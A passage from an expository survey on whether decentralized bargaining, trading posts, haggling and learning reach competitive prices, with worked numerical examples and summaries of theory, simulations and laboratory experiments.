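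A market without newcomers supports Gale's view. Everyone arrives on the first day, again with two buyers for each seller and a very large number of both. Every seller meets a buyer, and in equilibrium each pair trades at once. A buyer who refused would be left with many other buyers and almost no sellers, so waiting is worth nothing to him and he accepts a price of 1. A seller who refused would be certain to meet another buyer the next day. Her expected payoff from that meeting is V = 1/2 + δV/2, so V = 1/(2 − δ). A buyer who names the price therefore has to offer δV = δ/(2 − δ), which is 0.82 when δ is 0.9 and 0.98 when δ is 0.99. Everyone who will ever trade is present on the first day, so stock and flow are the same, and the price approaches the competitive price of 1 as δ approaches 1.

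The flow of new traders can also determine the price. Suppose that each day 150 buyers who value the good at 1 could enter, along with 100 sellers whose cost is 0 and 100 whose cost is 0.5. If the price were 0.6, all 200 sellers would enter but only 150 could sell. Unsold sellers would pile up, each would meet buyers less and less often, and the price would fall. If the price were 0.4, only 100 sellers would enter, buyers would pile up and the price would rise. The numbers of waiting buyers and sellers can stay constant only at a price of 0.5, where half of the high-cost sellers stay away. Gale proved that as the loss from delay shrinks to zero, prices approach the level at which equal numbers of buyers and sellers enter.

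So the price of 2/3 does not show that bargaining fails to be competitive, but a price of 0.1 would also have been competitive by Gale's benchmark. When equal numbers of identical buyers and identical sellers enter, competitive theory does not predict a particular price. The price then depends on how many of each are already waiting, which is a result of the market's history.

### Many goods and many meetings

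A market with one indivisible good leaves out the choice of quantities, which is central to general equilibrium theory. Gale added it in 1986 in two papers called *Bargaining and Competition*. His traders form a continuum, own bundles of several goods and meet at random. In each meeting, one of the two, chosen at random, proposes an exchange of any amounts, and the other accepts or refuses. Both then move on to other partners with whatever they now own. Traders leave when they are satisfied and consume the bundle they then hold. Waiting does not lower a trader's payoff, but someone who never leaves gets nothing. Traders can see what a partner currently owns but not the partner's past actions.

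Gale proved that every equilibrium gives everyone a competitive bundle. The proof starts with people who are about to leave the market. They are willing to leave with the goods they have, so they accept any exchange that makes them better off.

Suppose the wash sales example now has a great many farmers and merchants. Each farmer starts with 3 units of the good and 1 of money, and each merchant with 1 and 3. If farmers left with 2.5 units of the good and 1.5 of money, and merchants with 1.5 and 2.5, another trader could buy 0.1 units of the good from a departing farmer for 0.08 and sell them to a departing merchant for 0.12. The farmer and the merchant would both be better off, and the trader would keep 0.04. He could repeat this with other people as often as he liked, so he would never be content to stop, and this can't be an equilibrium. Everyone who leaves must value the good at the same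 price, or another trader could profit in this way.

At that common price, a trader can buy or sell as much as she wants, provided she does it in small steps. Suppose the people leaving each own 2 units of the good and 2 of money, so they value the good at 1, and a farmer wants to sell 1 unit. One person will pay at most 0.667 for it, because he would then have 3 units of the good and need at least 1.333 of money to be as well off as before. If she sells a tenth of a unit to each of ten people, she gets up to 0.952 in total. If she sells a hundredth to each of a hundred people, she gets up to 0.995. So she can come as close as she likes to any bundle she could afford at a price of 1.

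In equilibrium, everybody gets a bundle at least as good as the best one they could afford at the common price. Such a bundle must cost at least as much as their endowment. Since the bundles add up to the endowments, each costs exactly as much as its owner's endowment. Everybody therefore has their best affordable bundle, and the result is a competitive equilibrium.

When traders bargain in pairs, the absence of trade is an equilibrium only if the endowments are already efficient. A seller who turns up alone at a trading post gains nothing, but a farmer who meets a merchant can propose an exchange that benefits both. The merchant accepts because she can always leave with what she receives. This argument needs an equilibrium concept that, unlike Nash equilibrium, requires traders to respond sensibly to every offer, including offers that nobody makes in equilibrium.

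This proof uses all of Gale's assumptions. The continuum of traders gives the farmer a hundred partners and ensures that one farmer's sales don't affect the price. Free delay lets her wait to meet them all, and repeated trading lets her split the sale, which is worth a third of a unit of money to her here. Smooth preferences ensure that someone with 2 units of each good will pay nearly 1 per unit for a little more, whereas someone who wanted the two goods only in pairs would pay nothing. Finally, the hundredth partner must not know about the other ninety-nine, or he might treat her differently.

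McLennan and Sonnenschein (1991), in *Sequential Bargaining as a Noncooperative Foundation for Walrasian Equilibrium*, proved a similar result for markets that newcomers keep entering. The outcome is competitive for the economy made up of the entrants, which extends Gale's answer to Rubinstein and Wolinsky to many goods. They dropped Gale's assumption that traders' characteristics are widely dispersed, but showed that the result depends on anonymity, meaning that traders cannot observe how their partners behaved in the past.

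### What memory can do to the price

In *Decentralized Trading, Strategic Behaviour and the Walrasian Outcome* (1990), Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed that memory can support noncompetitive prices in a market with few traders. When there are more buyers than sellers, nobody else enters and traders lose nothing by waiting, the only competitive price is 1, the value buyers place on the good. But if traders can treat each other according to what happened in earlier meetings, any price between 0 and 1 can be an equilibrium.

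A seller faces two buyers, Dan and Ed, and all three see every offer. Everyone expects Dan to buy the good for 0.3. The seller would rather sell to Ed for 0.6, and Ed would gain 0.4 by accepting. But everyone also expects that if she asks Ed for more than 0.3, Ed will replace Dan as the buyer at 0.3. So Ed refuses, because he can gain 0.7 by waiting.

Suppose instead that Ed offers 0.6 himself. Everyone expects the price to be 1 from then on, so the seller refuses and waits for 1. The same happens if Dan offers less than 0.3, so he doesn't try it. Nobody can gain by acting differently, and each threat is credible because whoever carries it out is better off doing so. The same scheme supports any other price in place of 0.3.

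If traders' behavior can't depend on past events, the scheme fails. Let V be the least the seller can be sure of getting if she keeps looking. The two buyers have at most 1 − V to share, so at any time at least one of them expects no more than half of that. He would accept a price of 1 − (1 − V)/2. The seller can wait until she meets such a buyer and gets to name the price, so V must be at least 1 − (1 − V)/2, which is possible only if V = 1. If she expected 0.3, for example, one buyer would expect at most 0.35, and she could sell to him for 0.65. This step fails in the scheme with Dan and Ed because asking the weaker buyer for a high price makes him the stronger one.

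To behave like Dan and Ed, real traders would have to keep track of offers that concern other people and agree on what each one means. That seems far-fetched for strangers in a city, though less so for a few dealers who meet every week. Gale's 2000 book, *Strategic Foundations of General Equilibrium*, looks for reasons why anonymity might hold in large markets, so that the theory doesn't have to assume it. One possible reason is continuity. If people react only slightly to slight changes in what they observe, one trader's conduct can't set off a switch to a very different price.

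Excluding memory doesn't always make prices competitive. In 2006, Gale and Hamid Sabourian found that when buyers differ in their values and sellers in their costs, strategies that depend only on who is still in the market can also support noncompetitive prices. The argument about the weaker buyer relies on both buyers valuing the good equally.

### Not knowing what the other side would pay

So far, both people in a meeting know how much the other values the good. If they don't, a single meeting can waste much of the gain from trade. Suppose a seller with a cost of 0 makes one offer to a buyer whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A price of p sells with probability 1 − p, so she earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 0.5, so she asks for 0.5. Half the time they don't trade, although both could have gained.

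Mark Satterthwaite and Artyom Shneyerov showed in 2007 that this waste disappears in a large market where people can try again. In their model, new buyers and sellers keep entering, and each knows only their own value or cost. In every period each buyer goes to a random seller, so a seller may face no buyers, one or several. She holds an auction with a minimum price, and the highest bidder who meets it pays his bid. Those who don't trade can go on to the next period, but staying in the market costs them money and delays their trade. As the periods get shorter, a failed meeting wastes less time and money, and all prices approach the competitive price for the flow of entrants. *Walrasian non-tâtonnement* (Riane and David, 2026), a study of hagglers who follow simple rules instead of strategies, reports this result. An equilibrium exists when periods are short enough and impatience is small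 compared with the cost of taking part.

Private information about values hardly matters when traders can try again soon and at little cost. Suppose a buyer expects to find the good elsewhere for 0.6. If he values it at 1, waiting is worth about 0.4 to him, so he will pay at most about 0.6 now. If he values it at 0.7, waiting is worth about 0.1, so his limit is again about 0.6. A seller therefore loses almost nothing by not knowing which buyer she faces. Buyers who value the good at less than 0.6 stay out if taking part costs money.

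Several buyers may bid for the same unit, so these meetings are not purely in pairs. Competition within each auction helps the seller, but she still can't get much more than 0.6 from buyers who can go elsewhere tomorrow.

### Few traders

When two people can trade only with each other, the outcome depends heavily on what they may propose. If either can propose any exchange, the more patient one gets the larger share of the gains, and the result has no particular link to competitive prices. Under a more restrictive rule, they take turns naming only a price, and the person who receives the offer either refuses or chooses how much to trade at that price.

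Take again the lone seller with 1 unit of the good and the lone buyer with 1 unit of money. At a price of 2, she would like to sell half a unit, but he would like to buy only a quarter. She is therefore better off when he names that price and she chooses the quantity than when she names it and he chooses. If refusing costs almost nothing, he can name a lower price that she would still rather accept than refuse and name 2 herself. By the same reasoning, she can raise any price below 1. They want to trade the same amount, half a unit, only at a price of 1, where it doesn't matter who chooses the quantity. This is the competitive outcome, even though neither trader has rivals or takes prices as given.

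When there are several traders and the goods differ, people also have to find the right partners. *Decentralized Dynamics in Trading Networks* (Finster, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) cites Matthew Elliott and Francesco Nava's 2019 work for the result that bargaining in pairs can produce efficient, price-taking outcomes. But Elliott and Nava, who studied a fixed group of traders who leave once matched and whose strategies depend only on who is left, found that such markets often clear inefficiently, through wrong matches or delay.

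Suppose two sellers each have a house they don't need. House 1 is worth 10 to Dan and 6 to Ed, and house 2 is worth nothing to Dan and 4 to Ed. It is efficient for Dan to buy house 1 and Ed to buy house 2. If each pair bargains as though the other pair didn't exist and everyone is equally likely to make an offer, they split the gains evenly, at prices of 5 and 2. Ed gains 2 from house 2 and would gain only 1 from house 1 at a price of 5, so nobody wants to change partners, and bargaining is efficient when the traders are patient.

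Now suppose house 1 is worth 8 to Ed. At a price of 5 he would gain 3 from it, so he and its owner would both do better by agreeing on 5.5. Competitive prices would prevent this by making house 1 cost at least 4 more than house 2. But the owner of house 1 can ask for that much only while Ed is still looking. Once he has bought house 2, Dan is the only buyer left and she gets 5. To avoid that risk, she sometimes sells to Ed first, and the two houses then produce gains of 8 instead of 14. Competitive prices exist in both cases, but bargaining reliably produces the efficient matches only if nobody wants another partner when each pair splits its gains evenly.

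### Prices and proposals chosen at the same time

In all these models, one person makes an offer and another answers it. In Riane's *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2026), all traders act at the same time. Each sets a price for every good they might sell and states how much they want to buy from and sell to each other trader. The amount traded between two people is the smaller of what one wants to sell and what the other wants to buy. Traders can't spend more on purchases, at the sellers' prices, than they earn from their own sales.

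Not trading is then always an equilibrium, as at a trading post, because a proposal has no effect unless the other person also makes one. Riane proves that there is also an equilibrium with trade when the economy contains a trade cycle with gains. This is a chain of two or more people in which each sells one good to the next, the last sells to the first, and everyone gains from swapping some amount one for one. The person who wants to trade the smallest amount determines how much everyone trades. Smaller amounts can be equilibria too, so there are usually many.

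The one-for-one rate comes from the rules, not from supply and demand. Each seller's prices must add up to 1. The buyers have already stated their quantities, so a seller loses no sales by raising her price and assigns the whole total to the one good she sells. As Riane acknowledges, the terms of trade then depend on the units in which people measure goods. Suppose a farmer owns 3 loaves and 1 bottle of wine, a merchant owns 1 loaf and 3 bottles, and both have logarithmic utility. If they count wine in bottles, they can swap a loaf for a bottle, which is the competitive trade. If they count it in half-bottles, a loaf buys only half a bottle, and the farmer wants to sell just half a loaf, for a quarter of a bottle. The clearing rules of Dubey, Sahi and Shubik exclude this dependence on units.

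In a numerical example with three traders and two indivisible goods, Riane finds nineteen equilibria, eight of which are efficient among the outcomes the rules allow. If two of the three traders can't deal with each other directly, only two equilibria remain, and neither is efficient.

Prices respond to market conditions once traders care about whom they deal with and dislike straying far from other people's prices. An equilibrium still exists under suitable conditions, but it may involve no trade. Riane leaves open whether an equilibrium with trade always exists with these preferences, in the version with money, and in economies that lack a trade cycle with gains. In Gale's market, the farmer avoids this difficulty by making the merchant an offer and waiting for her answer.

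## Reaching the price: trade and learning away from equilibrium

Most of the results so far describe traders already in equilibrium, without explaining how they get there. People who trade without knowing the equilibrium might come to agree on a price, and that price might also be the competitive price of the economy they started in. Agreeing on some price is much easier than reaching the original competitive price, because trades made along the way can change the competitive price. The auctioneer forbids such trades for this reason.

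### Pairs who trade whenever both gain

In 1973 Allan Feldman studied a market where people meet two at a time and swap bundles of goods until the pair has nothing left to gain, and then another pair meets. He showed that their holdings approach efficient allocations if there is a money-like good that everyone always wants more of. Without such a good, trade can stop before the allocation is efficient. For example, suppose Ann has an apple, Bob has a loaf and Carl has a bottle of cider. All three might gain from a three-way exchange even though no two of them can make a deal.

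Deride, Jofré and Rockafellar (2023), in *Reaching an Equilibrium of Prices and Holdings of Goods*, made each meeting more like an ordinary sale. Two people trade one good at a time, and the buyer always pays in money. Each trader has a value for every good, meaning the price per unit she would pay for a little more of it, and this value changes as her holdings change. She sells only at or above her value plus a margin, and buys only at or below her value minus a margin. If the seller's lowest price doesn't exceed the buyer's highest, they trade at some price in between. They trade the smaller of the amounts each wants to trade at that price. Once no pair can trade, everyone cuts their margins and trading resumes.

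Deride and colleagues proved that this process always settles down if nobody ever gives up the last of any good. Each trade raises both partners' utility by at least a fixed multiple of the square of their margins. Utility can't rise without limit, so trade at given margins stops after a finite number of sales. At that point, any two people's values for a good differ by less than the sum of their margins. As the margins shrink to zero, the values become equal and serve as prices at which nobody wants to trade, so the allocation is efficient.

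Feldman's result leaves open whether the holdings settle on one allocation or keep returning to several. Deride and colleagues showed that they settle on one. Nobody's utility ever falls, so if the holdings kept returning to several allocations, everyone would be equally well off in each. But then the average of two of them would make somebody better off and nobody worse off, which is impossible if both are efficient.

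The final prices depend on who met whom. Suppose Ann owns 8 units of a good and 1 unit of money, while Dan and Ed each own 1 unit of the good and 4 of money. Ann has utility log(good) + log(money), Dan has 2 log(good) + log(money), and Ed has log(good) + 2 log(money). If all three took prices as given, Ann would spend half her wealth on the good, Dan two thirds and Ed one third, so the competitive price is 0.9.

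Suppose the margins are negligible and each pair trades at the price where one wants to buy as much as the other wants to sell. The two paths in the table differ only in whom Ann meets first.

| Trade | Ann meets Dan first | Price | Ann meets Ed first | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann and Dan | 0.73 | Ann and Ed | 0.39 |
| 2 | Ann and Ed | 1.01 | Ann and Dan | 1.25 |
| 3 | Dan and Ed | 0.85 | Dan and Ed | 0.63 |
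| 4 | Ann and Dan | 0.95 | Ann and Dan | 0.99 |
| 5 | Ann and Ed | 0.91 | Ann and Ed | 0.81 |
| 6 | Dan and Ed | 0.93 | Dan and Ed | 0.88 |
| Limit | | 0.92 | | 0.85 |

Whoever reaches Ann first gets a bargain, because she has plenty of the good and hardly any money. If Dan is first, he ends with about 4.0 units of the good and 1.8 of money, compared with 3.6 and 1.6 in the competitive equilibrium. He likes the good and the bargain makes him richer, so the final price is above 0.9. If Ed is first, he ends with 2.3 units of the good and 3.9 of money, instead of 1.8 and 3.3. He prefers to hold money, so the final price is below 0.9. Both outcomes are efficient and everyone agrees on the price, but neither price is the competitive price for the starting endowments.

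Deride and colleagues ran 50 simulations of five traders with nine goods and money, choosing the meetings at random. The traders reached common prices in every run, but these prices differed between runs. In one reported run, all nine prices ended below their competitive levels, by up to 6%.

The gap is far larger in the second example. Two traders each own 80 units of the good the other mainly wants, but only 2 units of money. A third trader has 10 units of money and 10 of each good. In one run, the third trader ends up with about three quarters of both goods, compared with about 7% in the competitive equilibrium, and the final holdings imply prices about a tenth of the competitive ones. This is probably because the first two traders must pay in money and soon run short of it, so the third can buy from them cheaply.

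Deride and colleagues take these differences as evidence that Walrasian prices are artificial. That seems too strong, because their traders accept any gain and never hold out for a better one. Ann does worse on both paths than in the competitive equilibrium, and she would have done better to refuse Ed's 0.39. In Gale's market, where traders bargain strategically and lose nothing by waiting, such refusals make the outcome competitive.

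The assumption that nobody trades away all they have of a good also matters. In an example without it, trade sometimes stalled before reaching an equilibrium.

### Opening the trading post again

At a trading post, large traders hold back, so gains from trade remain when the post closes. For the six traders, reopening the post doesn't help if sellers only sell and buyers only buy. After the first round, a seller values the good at 9/14. She again expects to make half the offers and earn half the price on an extra unit, so she sells only if the price is above 9/7. A buyer values the good at 12/7 and pays a third more than the price for an extra unit, so he buys only if the price is below 9/7. So nobody trades in the second round or any later one.

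Wash sales can keep traders from getting stuck. The two farmers each start with 3 units of the good and 1 of money, and the two merchants each start with the reverse. Without wash sales, they also get stuck, with each farmer holding 2.67 units of the good instead of the competitive 2. Now suppose that in every round each farmer bids all her money and each merchant offers all his good, on top of the net trade they want. Each farmer then holds 2.19 units after one round, 2.03 after two and 2.004 after three. The wash sales keep total bids and offers at the trading post large, which reduces everyone's market power and lets them use up the remaining gains from trade.

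In 2004, Sayantan Ghosal and Massimo Morelli studied repeated trade at trading posts, both by traders who treat each round as the last, as the farmers do here, and by traders who anticipate later rounds. Mandel and Gintis summarise the result as showing that, if traders may retrade, the game can support competitive equilibria in the limit of infinitely many rounds.

Traders may not reach the competitive allocation even when they can. The farmers and merchants reach it because the price is 1 in every round. If the six traders make their first trades at 9/7 and then find a way to use up the remaining gains at a price of 1, each seller ends with about 0.55 of the good and 0.55 of money instead of 0.5 of each, and each buyer ends with about 0.23 of each instead of 0.25. Retrading removes the waste, but the buyers don't recover what they lost in the first round.

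### Haggling at a sheep market

In Deride's model, traders can always correct an early mistake by trading again. But at the sheep markets held in Morocco before the festival of Eid al-Adha, most people buy or sell and go home. Riane and David model one such day. Each buyer has a current offer and a private maximum, and each seller has an asking price and a private minimum. They meet at random. If the seller asks no more than the buyer offers, they trade at the asking price. Otherwise, each concedes a random share of the gap, within their private limits. If the offer now equals or exceeds the asking price, they trade at the seller's new price. If not, they part and take their new prices to their next meetings.

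Riane and David proved that the market ends in a state where no two remaining people could make a deal. Everyone remaining has conceded all they can. If the highest remaining offer is below the lowest remaining asking price, as it was in all their simulations, these two prices form a bracket. Every buyer with a maximum above the bottom of the bracket has bought a sheep, and every seller with a minimum below the top has sold one.

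At least as many sheep therefore change hands as in the competitive equilibrium. Riane and David draw this conclusion for when the competitive price lies inside the bracket, but it holds wherever the bracket lies. If the bracket is above the competitive price, everyone willing to sell at that price has sold, and if it is below, everyone willing to buy at that price has bought.

More trades can produce a smaller total gain. Suppose two buyers value a sheep at 10 and 5, and two sellers have costs of 3 and 8. At a competitive price, say 6, only the first buyer and the first seller trade, for a total gain of 7. If the buyer at 10 instead happens to trade with the seller at 8, and the buyer at 5 with the seller at 3, there are two trades but the total gain is only 4. The seller with a cost of 8 would then gain by buying a sheep from the buyer who values his at 5, but both have already left the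 market.

Riane and David use simulations to estimate how close the bracket is to the competitive price and how many extra trades there are, because the theorems do not determine either. The simulations have 2,000 buyers and 2,000 sellers, whose private limits have a standard deviation of 600 dirhams, and the competitive price is around 3,250. The table gives averages over five runs. At each meeting, a person concedes a random share of the gap, drawn uniformly between zero and the maximum shown.

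| Buyers concede up to | Sellers concede up to | Trades, relative to competitive number | Average price, relative to competitive price | Final bracket, relative to competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.04 | −117 | −13 to −9 |
| 30% | 30% | 1.16 | −158 | −16 to +6 |
| 80% | 80% | 1.23 | −175 | −21 to +14 |
| 30% | 5% | 1.10 | +23 | −22 to −2 |
| 5% | 30% | 1.09 | −312 | +17 to +29 |

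The bracket is always within 30 dirhams of the competitive price, but the prices people pay can be much further away. When both sides concede equally fast, the average price is below the competitive price, because sellers with low costs ask for less and sell first. In one run, the first third of the trades averaged 315 dirhams below the competitive price and the last third only 54 below. The trades at the end of the day therefore make the market look more competitive than the full day's trades do.

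New arrivals can also move the bracket. When Riane and David added 500 sheep partway through the day, the bracket ended 84 to 145 dirhams below the competitive price for the people present when the sheep arrived. They conjecture that with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, the bracket and the number of trades both become competitive as concessions become very small. The simulations are consistent with this conjecture, but nobody has proved it.

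### Negotiating before anyone delivers

Early trades can't distort the price if nobody delivers anything until the negotiations are over. Lock, Evans and colleagues (2024) designed such a negotiation in *Decentralized Convergence to Equilibrium Prices in Trading Networks*, and Finster and colleagues worked out how its prices behave. In their market, each possible contract is the sale of one indivisible item by a particular seller to a particular buyer. A trader may buy in some contracts and sell in others. Traders measure gains in money, and an extra unit is worth the same to them however much they have.

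For each contract, the buyer has a bid and the seller has an asking price. In each round, one trader, chosen at random, looks at her partners' current offers and chooses the contracts she wants at those prices. She matches the partner's offer on each of these. On the others, she bids one small step below the seller's asking price if she is the buyer, or asks one step above the buyer's bid if she is the seller. She responds again only after a partner changes an offer. Bargaining ends when every trader has responded to her partners' latest offers, and the contracts with matching offers go ahead.

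In an example from Finster and colleagues, a buyer wants one unit, worth 3 to her, and two sellers each have a cost of 2. Offers change in steps of 0.5. The buyer starts by bidding 2 to the first seller and 2.5 to the second, who ask 2.5 and 3. Both sellers accept her bids. She prefers the first deal, so she cuts her second bid to 2, which the second seller also accepts. When she cuts it again to 1.5, he refuses and keeps asking for 2. Nobody now wants to change an offer, and the buyer pays the competitive price of 2.

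The general result is that the midpoint between the two offers on each contract rises on average in the next round if the buyer wants the contract at the price she faces and the seller doesn't, and falls on average in the opposite case. The pairs therefore adjust prices much as an auctioneer would, although each trader sees only her own partners' offers. Prices don't cycle as they do in Scarf's economy, because here people's wealth doesn't affect which contracts they want.

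Finster and colleagues proved that after enough rounds, the offers are very probably close to competitive prices, whenever such prices exist. The remaining distance is proportional to the step size, and the number of rounds needed grows with the initial distance divided by the step size. Smaller steps therefore give more accurate prices but take longer. The theorem covers any network in which every combination of contracts has a finite value to each trader. It also covers networks where some combinations are impossible for some traders, provided that everyone treats contracts as substitutes. Under this condition, for instance, a fall in the price of one purchase never makes a trader want more of her other purchases. The condition also guarantees that competitive prices exist.

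The talks may nevertheless never end. Lock and colleagues proved that they end with probability one when the network of contracts has no loops, whatever the traders' preferences. With substitutes, the same is true if every part of the network with at least two traders can be split in two by cutting at most two contracts. Finster and colleagues raised this limit to three. They also showed that talks end on any network if every trader has a separate fixed cost for each sale, because each seller's asking price then moves only towards her cost. The same holds if every trader has a separate fixed value for each purchase.

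If talks end and contracts are substitutes, the sum of the gaps between the offers on rejected contracts limits both the error in prices and the gains lost. If all values are whole numbers and the step is smaller than 1 divided by the number of contracts, the final deals are efficient.

With four contracts the talks can go on for ever. Suppose one buyer and one seller can sign contracts A, B, C and D. The buyer gains 1 from having B or D, unless she also has both A and C. The seller can supply any one contract, or any two, at no cost, except that A and B together cost her 1. Any three cost her 1, and all four cost her 2. Prices of zero are competitive, and signing C and D achieves the full gain of 1. But with a step of 0.01, the offers can go round like this:

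| Contracts with matching offers | Total gain | Next to answer | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0 | Buyer | A and B |
| A and B | 0 | Seller | B and D |
| B and D | 1 | Buyer | C and D |
| C and D | 1 | Seller | A and C |

The midpoint prices stay within 0.01 of zero, so they are always almost exactly right. Yet half of the time the matching offers are for contracts that yield no gain, and a smaller step doesn't change this. The last switch happens because the seller, facing bids of zero, is indifferent between the harmless pairs and supplies the one that comes first on her list. Finster and colleagues note that if she kept C and D, the talks would end. But a slight preference for contracts early in the list would lead her to the same choice, so the cycle doesn't depend on exact indifference.

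This example refutes a conjecture by Lock and colleagues that talks between two traders always end when contracts are substitutes. They based the conjecture on extensive simulations, all of which converged. But in the simulations they report, each buyer and seller traded at most one unit, which excludes preferences like those in this example.

Finster and colleagues also give each contract a single public price, which a clock adjusts after each trader's report. If the steps shrink over time, this price converges exactly to the competitive prices, provided they exist and every combination of contracts has a finite value. In both versions, traders respond to current prices without considering how their responses will affect later prices. A buyer who understood the protocol might refuse a good offer in order to lower the price.

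### Copying prices that work

Mandel and Gintis keep the competitive price fixed in another way. Each trader starts every period with the same endowment, so trades in one period don't affect wealth in the next. Each trader has a private list of the lowest prices she will accept for the goods she sells and the highest she will pay for the goods she buys. An exchange rule turns these lists into trades. Between periods, traders revise their lists, for example by copying traders who did better.

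Their main theorem is that the strict Nash equilibria are exactly the states where everyone uses the same competitive prices. In a strict equilibrium, anyone who changes strategy ends up worse off, whereas in an ordinary Nash equilibrium they might do equally well. At these prices, a seller who asks for more sells nothing, and one who asks for less earns less. A buyer who offers less gets nothing and, by the theorem, one who offers more does not benefit.

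When prices are not competitive, the conditions on the exchange rule ensure that some trader can change a price without being worse off. If a good is in short supply, some buyer can safely raise his limit price. If there is no shortage and sellers ask different prices, a seller with a higher price can safely cut it.

Strictness matters for imitation because, near a strict equilibrium, anyone who tries another price does worse than the people who stay put, so nobody copies the experiment and it dies out. In other states, some departures do no worse and can spread. Mandel and Gintis combine their theorem with a standard result from evolutionary game theory: for a wide class of learning rules under which people tend to move from worse strategies to better ones, only strict equilibria recover from every small disturbance. The result also holds for some rules based only on a person's own experience,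 so traders needn't see how well others are doing.

The theorem doesn't show that traders get near the competitive prices in the first place. If there are several competitive equilibria, each is stable, and the starting point may determine which one traders reach.

Reaching a competitive price also depends heavily on the conditions placed on the exchange rule. Suppose one seller has 20 units and asks 1 per unit, and another has 6 units and asks 2. One buyer wants 20 units and will pay up to 1 per unit, and another wants 5 units and will pay up to 2. If the rule arranges as much trade as possible, the first buyer buys from the first seller and the second buyer buys from the second. Neither seller gains by changing price unless the second buyer would spend more at a lower price, so the two prices can persist.

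Mandel and Gintis exclude this by requiring that a seller who charges more than others can always cut her price without losing income. They argue that the second buyer would hardly pay 2 if he knew that someone was selling at 1. One rule that meets their conditions lets only the cheapest sellers of each good trade and serves the buyers with the highest limits first. Some trades are lost under this rule whenever prices differ, and that loss pushes traders towards a single price. But a rule that forbids all trade until everyone has the competitive prices also meets the conditions, even though no real market works that way.

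Mandel and Gintis tested a less stylised version by simulating Scarf's economy with 1,000 traders of each of the three types, who set their own prices and revised them by an evolutionary rule. They chose endowments that put the competitive prices in the ratio 40 : 20 : 1. Although their conditions need not hold in this version, they report that prices converged to the competitive equilibrium, whereas an auctioneer's prices in this economy circle it for ever.

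## Laboratory markets: do people reach competitive prices?

In most laboratory markets, the experimenter tells each buyer what a unit is worth and each seller what it costs, and pays traders their profits. A buyer with a value of 10 who pays 6 earns 4. Since the experimenter knows every value and cost, she can calculate the competitive price beforehand. She can also measure efficiency, the share of the largest possible total gain from trade that traders achieve.

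### From haggling to open bidding

Edward Chamberlin reported the first well-known market experiments in 1948. He gave his Harvard students cards with values and costs and let them haggle in pairs around the room for imaginary profits. They made more trades than the competitive number in 42 of 46 markets and never made fewer. The average price was below the competitive price in 39. Chamberlin could explain the extra trades but not the low prices. Extra trades happen when buyers with low values find sellers with low costs before buyers with higher values do. The simulated sheep market of Riane and David reproduces both the extra trades and the low prices.

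In experiments published in 1962, Vernon Smith made two changes to Chamberlin's design. All the traders could hear every bid and offer, and the same people traded with the same values over several trading days. Prices approached the competitive level. Martinelli, Wang and Zheng (2022), in *Competition with indivisibilities and few traders*, note that such double auctions reach competitive prices and full efficiency with as few as eight traders. Because Smith made both changes at once, comparing his markets with Chamberlin's doesn't show how much each contributed.

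Later experimenters looked for conditions in which the double auction fails. When Charles Holt and colleagues gave some traders market power in 1986, prices were above the competitive level in half of the markets. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* (Kimbrough and Smyth, 2018) studied markets where competitive prices would give one side nearly all the gains. Prices still converged to the competitive level even when traders knew everyone's values and costs, but market power consistently kept prices away from it. According to *Trading Institutions in Experimental Asset Markets*, the double auction's success with goods that people use at the end of the trading day doesn't carry over to a standard type of experiment with long-lived assets, where price bubbles form.

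### Traders who bid at random

In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with computer programs. They ran five double-auction markets, each with 12 programs that drew their bids and offers at random. A buyer's program could not bid more than its value, and a seller's program could not ask for less than its cost. Efficiency was at least 97% in every market, about the same as with human subjects. Programs without these limits did worse.

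High efficiency is weak evidence about prices. Suppose a market has one buyer with a value of 10 and one seller with a cost of 3. If they bid and offer at random, a bid will eventually exceed an offer, and they will trade at some price between 3 and 10. Efficiency is 100% whatever the price. In a larger market, buyers with high values can make high bids and sellers with low costs can make low offers, so the pairs with the most to gain tend to trade first. Martinelli and colleagues report that this order helps the random traders' prices approach the competitive level, because those who remain at the end of the day have values and costs close to that level.

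Gode and Sunder's result shows that a trading rule and budget limits can produce high efficiency without any strategic reasoning, but not that the rule stays efficient when traders do reason strategically. Traders at a trading post waste gains from trade by holding back to move the price, which random traders never do. Testing whether people hold back requires human subjects and a benchmark that allows for market power.

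### Trading posts with human subjects

Duffy, Matros and Temzelides (2011), in *Competitive behavior in market games*, ran such a test with 168 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Half the subjects started each round with 10 units of good x and 200 of good y, and their payoff was x²y points. The others started with 200 and 10, and their payoff was xy². Each subject could offer some of one good for the other or not trade. The computer then divided the goods by the trading-post rule. Groups of 4 or 20 people played 25 rounds, and each subject received $5 plus the payoff from one randomly chosen round, at $1 per 100,000 points.

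At the competitive equilibrium, the price is 1 and each subject gives up 130 units of the plentiful good. In the Nash equilibrium with trade, the price is also 1, but each subject gives up only 95 units in a group of 4 and 125 in a group of 20. As in the earlier example where the price was competitive but the trades were not, market power affects only the amounts traded.

In a third treatment, groups of 20 started with 135 and 75 units, the bundles they would have held after trading in the Nash equilibrium. The only Nash equilibrium is then no trade, although competitive traders would exchange another 5 units each. The table gives average bids over the last five rounds among those who traded.

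| Starting bundle | Group size | Nash bid | Competitive bid | Average bid, first type | Average bid, second type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 200 | 4 | 95 | 130 | 94 | 99 |
| 10 and 200 | 20 | 125 | 130 | 123 | 121 |
| 135 and 75 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 11 |

In the first two treatments, it is always a Nash equilibrium for nobody to trade, but no one stayed out during the last five rounds. The small groups came close to the Nash bids after about 5 rounds and the large groups after about 10.

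The incentives made it easy to start trading. A subject who kept the starting bundle earned 20 cents, compared with $11.58 in the Nash equilibrium with trade for a group of 4. If she bid 95 units and nobody bid on the other side, she lost those units, but her payoff fell by less than 10 cents. So the experiment shows that people open a market when trying costs them almost nothing and they could gain more than $11. It doesn't show what they would do if the gains were small or a wasted bid were expensive.

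The third treatment partly addresses this, since competitive trade would add only about 5 cents to a subject's payoff. In the last five rounds, subjects chose not to trade only about a third of the time. Otherwise they traded small amounts that earned them nothing. After swapping 10 units, a subject has 145 and 65, worth slightly less than 135 and 75. Duffy and colleagues suggest that subjects traded anyway because people in an experiment want to do something. Bids also fell from an average of 17 in the first five rounds to 10 in the last five, so the subjects may still have been learning when the session ended.

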